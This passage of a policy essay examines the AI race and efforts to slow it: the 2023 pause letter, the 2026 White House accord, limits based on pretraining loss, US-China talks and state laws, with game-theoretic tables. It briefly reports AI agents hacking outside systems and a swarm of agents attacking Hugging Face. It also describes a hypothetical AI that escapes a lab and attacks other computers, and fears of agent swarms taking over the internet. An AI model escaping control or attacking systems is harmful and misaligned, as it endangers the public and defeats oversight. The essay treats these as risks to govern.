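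The speed of this spread also affects how long a leader can usefully hold something back. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that open-weight progress had made it pointless to restrict such abilities to trusted users, but the dates suggest otherwise. Anthropic announced the Mythos preview in April, and GLM-5.3 came out in August with a score still five points lower on Epoch's cybersecurity index. Defenders with early access therefore had at least four months to repair software, the kind of preparation time AISI considers valuable. Open developers can also delay a release. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (Abdullahi) reports that Z.ai announced the model first and delayed the weights to finish its safety work.

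Four months is still short compared with the time that Bostrom's control work might take. If the best open-weight model is three months behind, a leader that paused for six weeks would lose half its lead. After a six-month pause, the open model would be three months ahead, and nobody could recall its published weights.

That calculation assumes that followers keep improving while the leader pauses. If the US official quoted by Reuters is right that Chinese developers depend mainly on distillation, a leader that withheld its new models would slow them down too, and would lose less of its lead by pausing. But it would have to persuade its closed rivals to withhold theirs as well, because followers could keep learning from any stronger model that a rival still sold access to.

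## Attempts to slow the race or agree on safety

A company or state that slows down alone risks losing its lead. Most attempts to make the race safer therefore involve asking rivals to slow down together or accept the same precautions.

### The pause letter and the promise to step aside

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and asked governments to impose one if the laboratories refused. No leading developer announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he thought the letter lacked technical detail. Musk, who had signed the letter, launched the AI company xAI in July.

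The pause might have tightened the race. OpenAI was well ahead, so at first the limit would have held back only OpenAI, giving its rivals six months to catch up. Unless the laboratories had also used the time to agree on precautions, the smaller gap between them could have made the race more dangerous, as it does in the 2013 model.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, objects that developers in 2023 had no good use for the time a pause would have given them. Their models could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to learn about later dangers would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk now, because current models show what can go wrong. The objection is fair for research on the models, but the letter also asked for work on regulation and auditing, which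 could have started with weaker models.

According to the White House (2023), seven leading companies made voluntary commitments on AI safety in July 2023, and eight more followed in September. These commitments covered precautions and did not limit how fast the companies developed AI.

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

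In the 2013 model, OpenAI's promise to stop competing and help a careful rival would remove the leader's closest competitor. Suppose capabilities are public, enmity is 0.5, and the leader is 0.1 ahead of the second team and 0.4 ahead of the third. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 while the second team competes, and 0.8 once that team joins it. The promise also rewards care, since a reckless leader would get no help. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough. The AI Futures Project expects some company to automate its research in 2027, so the two-year condition could arguably be met. But nobody can tell which company would do so first, and OpenAI is still competing.

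### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

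1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the faults it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
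4. An independent committee of the board that oversees all this work, receives the auditors' reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text states that laws might eventually be sensible. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

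Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. An auditor can confirm that a company's controls work as intended, but the company still decides what those controls are meant to do. The signing exposed a disagreement about the accord's purpose. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told journalists the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks declared that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

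On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The fourth layer addresses this weakness, since a board committee that received such warnings directly might have acted on them. But the accord gives no outsider the power to act if the board also ignores the warnings.

In the models, the accord could raise the companies' safety levels, but it does not change the number of companies or their reward for winning. Gan expects competitors to use much of any extra safety to go faster. The accord could also help the companies trust one another, but only if rivals could see the auditors' findings, and under the accord each company's auditors report to its own board.

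### Who would slow down, and on what terms

About two weeks before the signing, Amodei had asked for more. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown how badly such systems could behave. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

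The essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access its employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and, according to Amodei's November essay, has begun working with evaluators. Amodei also wants a law that requires risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit that prevents AI from fully automating its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier.

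The leading developers attach different conditions to slowing down:

| Who | What they offer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Embedded evaluators | None |
| Amodei, Anthropic | Limits on speed | Coordination among companies in democracies, with government support where the law makes this difficult |
| Pachocki, OpenAI | A halt at an agreed level of capability | A shared commitment by developers, until they reach a safety milestone |
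| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | To advocate a pause | Every competitor pauses too |

Government support matters because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. If a company fears prosecution, it can't safely make the promise to limit production that its rivals are waiting for.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf notes that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the slowdown plan from Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed it.

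A leader can benefit from some kinds of limit. A speed limit that slows every company to the same pace keeps the gaps between them. Under a ceiling, where all must stop at the same level, followers catch up with the leader and the race resumes with everyone close together. Leaders should therefore tend to favour speed limits, and followers should favour ceilings. Companies can still propose either one sincerely, but a ceiling needs to come with agreed precautions for when the race resumes.

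### What a limit should measure

Limiting computing power is attractive because outsiders can count chips. But Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a limit at that level would have allowed them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that AI algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, capabilities would keep rising under a fixed limit. A developer limited to 10²⁶ operations could after one year train a model that would previously have needed 6 × 10²⁶, and after two years one that would have needed 3.6 × 10²⁷.

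In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes comparing developers by pretraining loss, which falls when either algorithms or computing power improve. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a model gives to the token (a small piece of text) that actually comes next. At a loss of 0.7, perplexity is exp(0.7), or about 2, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

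Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and expects today's main methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well in that range. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Publishing the data helped competitors see where OpenAI stood, but Pachocki thought it was worth publishing anyway.

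There may be little time to agree on the limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) shows that loss on OpenAI's test data fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A developer would have needed 11 months to cross Pachocki's window at the earlier rate, but would need less than seven weeks at the later one.

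Kaplan, who replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wants above all to avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. As the basis for a limit, however, loss has drawbacks that a complete system would have to offset, because it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training.

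OpenAI's models show how much post-training can add to capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability, respectively. A limit on loss alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Anthropic has proposed publishing figures about its own research. These would show some of what loss doesn't measure, particularly whether a company is automating its research.

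Comparing loss between companies also requires some care. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.60. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the difference.

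Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily prepare a shared set of test data. They worry more about cheating. For example, a company could train a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, because it would assign zero probability to any word containing Z. Auditors would notice this trick, but might miss subtler ones unless they could read the training code and data.

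Their other main worry is that companies will discover better algorithms but not use them. If algorithms became six times as efficient during a one-year halt, a company that broke the agreement could exploit the whole improvement at once, and the temptation to do so would grow as the halt went on. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research on better algorithms, though they think the simple limit alone would still do more good than harm.

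Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would also limit computing power, but only what a company uses to make AI more capable. This is close to the common rule in Gan's model. The limit would slow the search for algorithms as well as the training of large models, because researchers need computing power for their experiments. Companies would have a reason to relabel capability research as something else, so Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. They would exempt some safety research and product work, although counting everything would be easier to enforce. One danger of this kind of limit is that a company could quickly move its computing power back to capability research.

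### Talks between the United States and China

A limit that binds only American companies would leave Chinese developers free to catch up. In February 2026 the US government opposed international rules. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes its delegation's "rejection of global governance" in favour of national AI sovereignty. China has been promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Brookings, and all 193 members of the United Nations met in Geneva for a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

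The two governments nevertheless began to talk. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had reached a further agreement, which Voice of America covers in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

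| Meeting | Reported agreement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| September | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | US announcement; Amodei links the hotline to a White House fact sheet |
| November | "Joint guardrails" are needed | Trump's remarks, without details |
| November | Both countries should keep AI "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |
| November | Humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's remarks, but no written statement released after the talks |

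Between the two meetings, on 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had refused to cooperate with China on AI safety despite the progress with Xi. About six weeks later, he was talking about joint guardrails. A Chinese official deciding whether to restrain a Chinese company would have little reason to rely on either statement.

A clearer precedent dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. Like Bessent's version of the Shenzhen agreement, that promise concerned the use of AI in war and did not limit how fast either country develops it.

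If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, a quick explanation through the incident channel might keep China from treating this as a deliberate attack. But the channel would not show whether a rival had slowed down, which is the information that helps firms hold back in Fudenberg and Koh's models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so an agreement on speed would be harder to verify than older arms agreements.

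### Laws as a floor under safety

A legal minimum, unlike a promise, doesn't depend on companies trusting their rivals to keep it. Suppose that capabilities are public, enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.1 ahead. Without a law, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and wins. If a law forbids anything below 0.6, the leader can choose 0.7 and still win, because the runner-up can no longer cut safety enough to overtake it.

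American state laws do not yet set such a minimum. They mostly require disclosure, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe:

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
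| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar disclosure, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

New York's law covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. That is less than 0.2 per cent of their revenue, so the fine alone would rarely outweigh the advantage of launching earlier. California requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which makes voluntary promises enforceable but also gives companies a reason to promise less. Its law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By Kaplan's figures, many of Anthropic's recent models may fall below that threshold.

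Congress has not passed a comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would delay the product but not necessarily the research behind it.

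The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to pacing AI development. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace a company's research staff before then.

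Anthropic's own bill was weaker in some respects. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the bill would have required the government to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model, and would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

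### Racing to stay ahead

Some people think slowing down is more dangerous than racing. In its two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI. It says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should above all avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Others want to speed up development. In 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, and in August 2026 Zuckerberg called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

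Safety is also an argument for being in front, because a leading company has more power to raise standards through the race to the top that Amodei describes. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

A country can want to stay ahead without wanting to go faster, because its lead also grows when a rival slows down. Limits on chip exports are meant to slow rivals, and Amodei supports both these limits and talks with China. In the 2013 model with public information, such limits make the leader safer if they increase its lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. If the lead doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 while enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety level would rise from 0.20 to 0.27.

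*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American race could provoke it to do so. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind. At most one country could win, and it might not be the United States. Fear of being overtaken, even if mistaken, could also make states quicker to go to war, and hurried developers could lose control of the AI. The paper recommends that the United States improve safety both alone and with others.

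Some invented numbers show where the two sides disagree. Suppose that a country which holds back builds an AI that is safe 90 per cent of the time. To favour the case for racing, assume that haste lowers this to 80 per cent for the United States but to 50 per cent for China. The United States wins 70 per cent of the time if both race, 30 per cent if only China does and 50 per cent if neither does. At enmity 0.5, a safe Chinese victory is worth half as much to the United States as its own:

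| What the countries do | Chance of a safe outcome | Value to the United States at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 71% | 0.64 |
| Only China races | 62% | 0.45 |
| Both hold back | 90% | 0.68 |

If China would race whenever the United States did, someone who cares only about avoiding a disaster should want the United States to hold back as long as the chance that China would race even then is below about 68 per cent. At an enmity of 0.5, the threshold falls to about 17 per cent. People who agree about the technical danger can therefore still disagree about racing if they disagree about China's intentions or about how bad a Chinese victory would be.

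China's intentions also depend on what it expects from the United States. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insists that the United States will keep its lead. If the Chinese government believes him, it has less reason to expect American restraint to last, and more reason to race even while the United States holds back.
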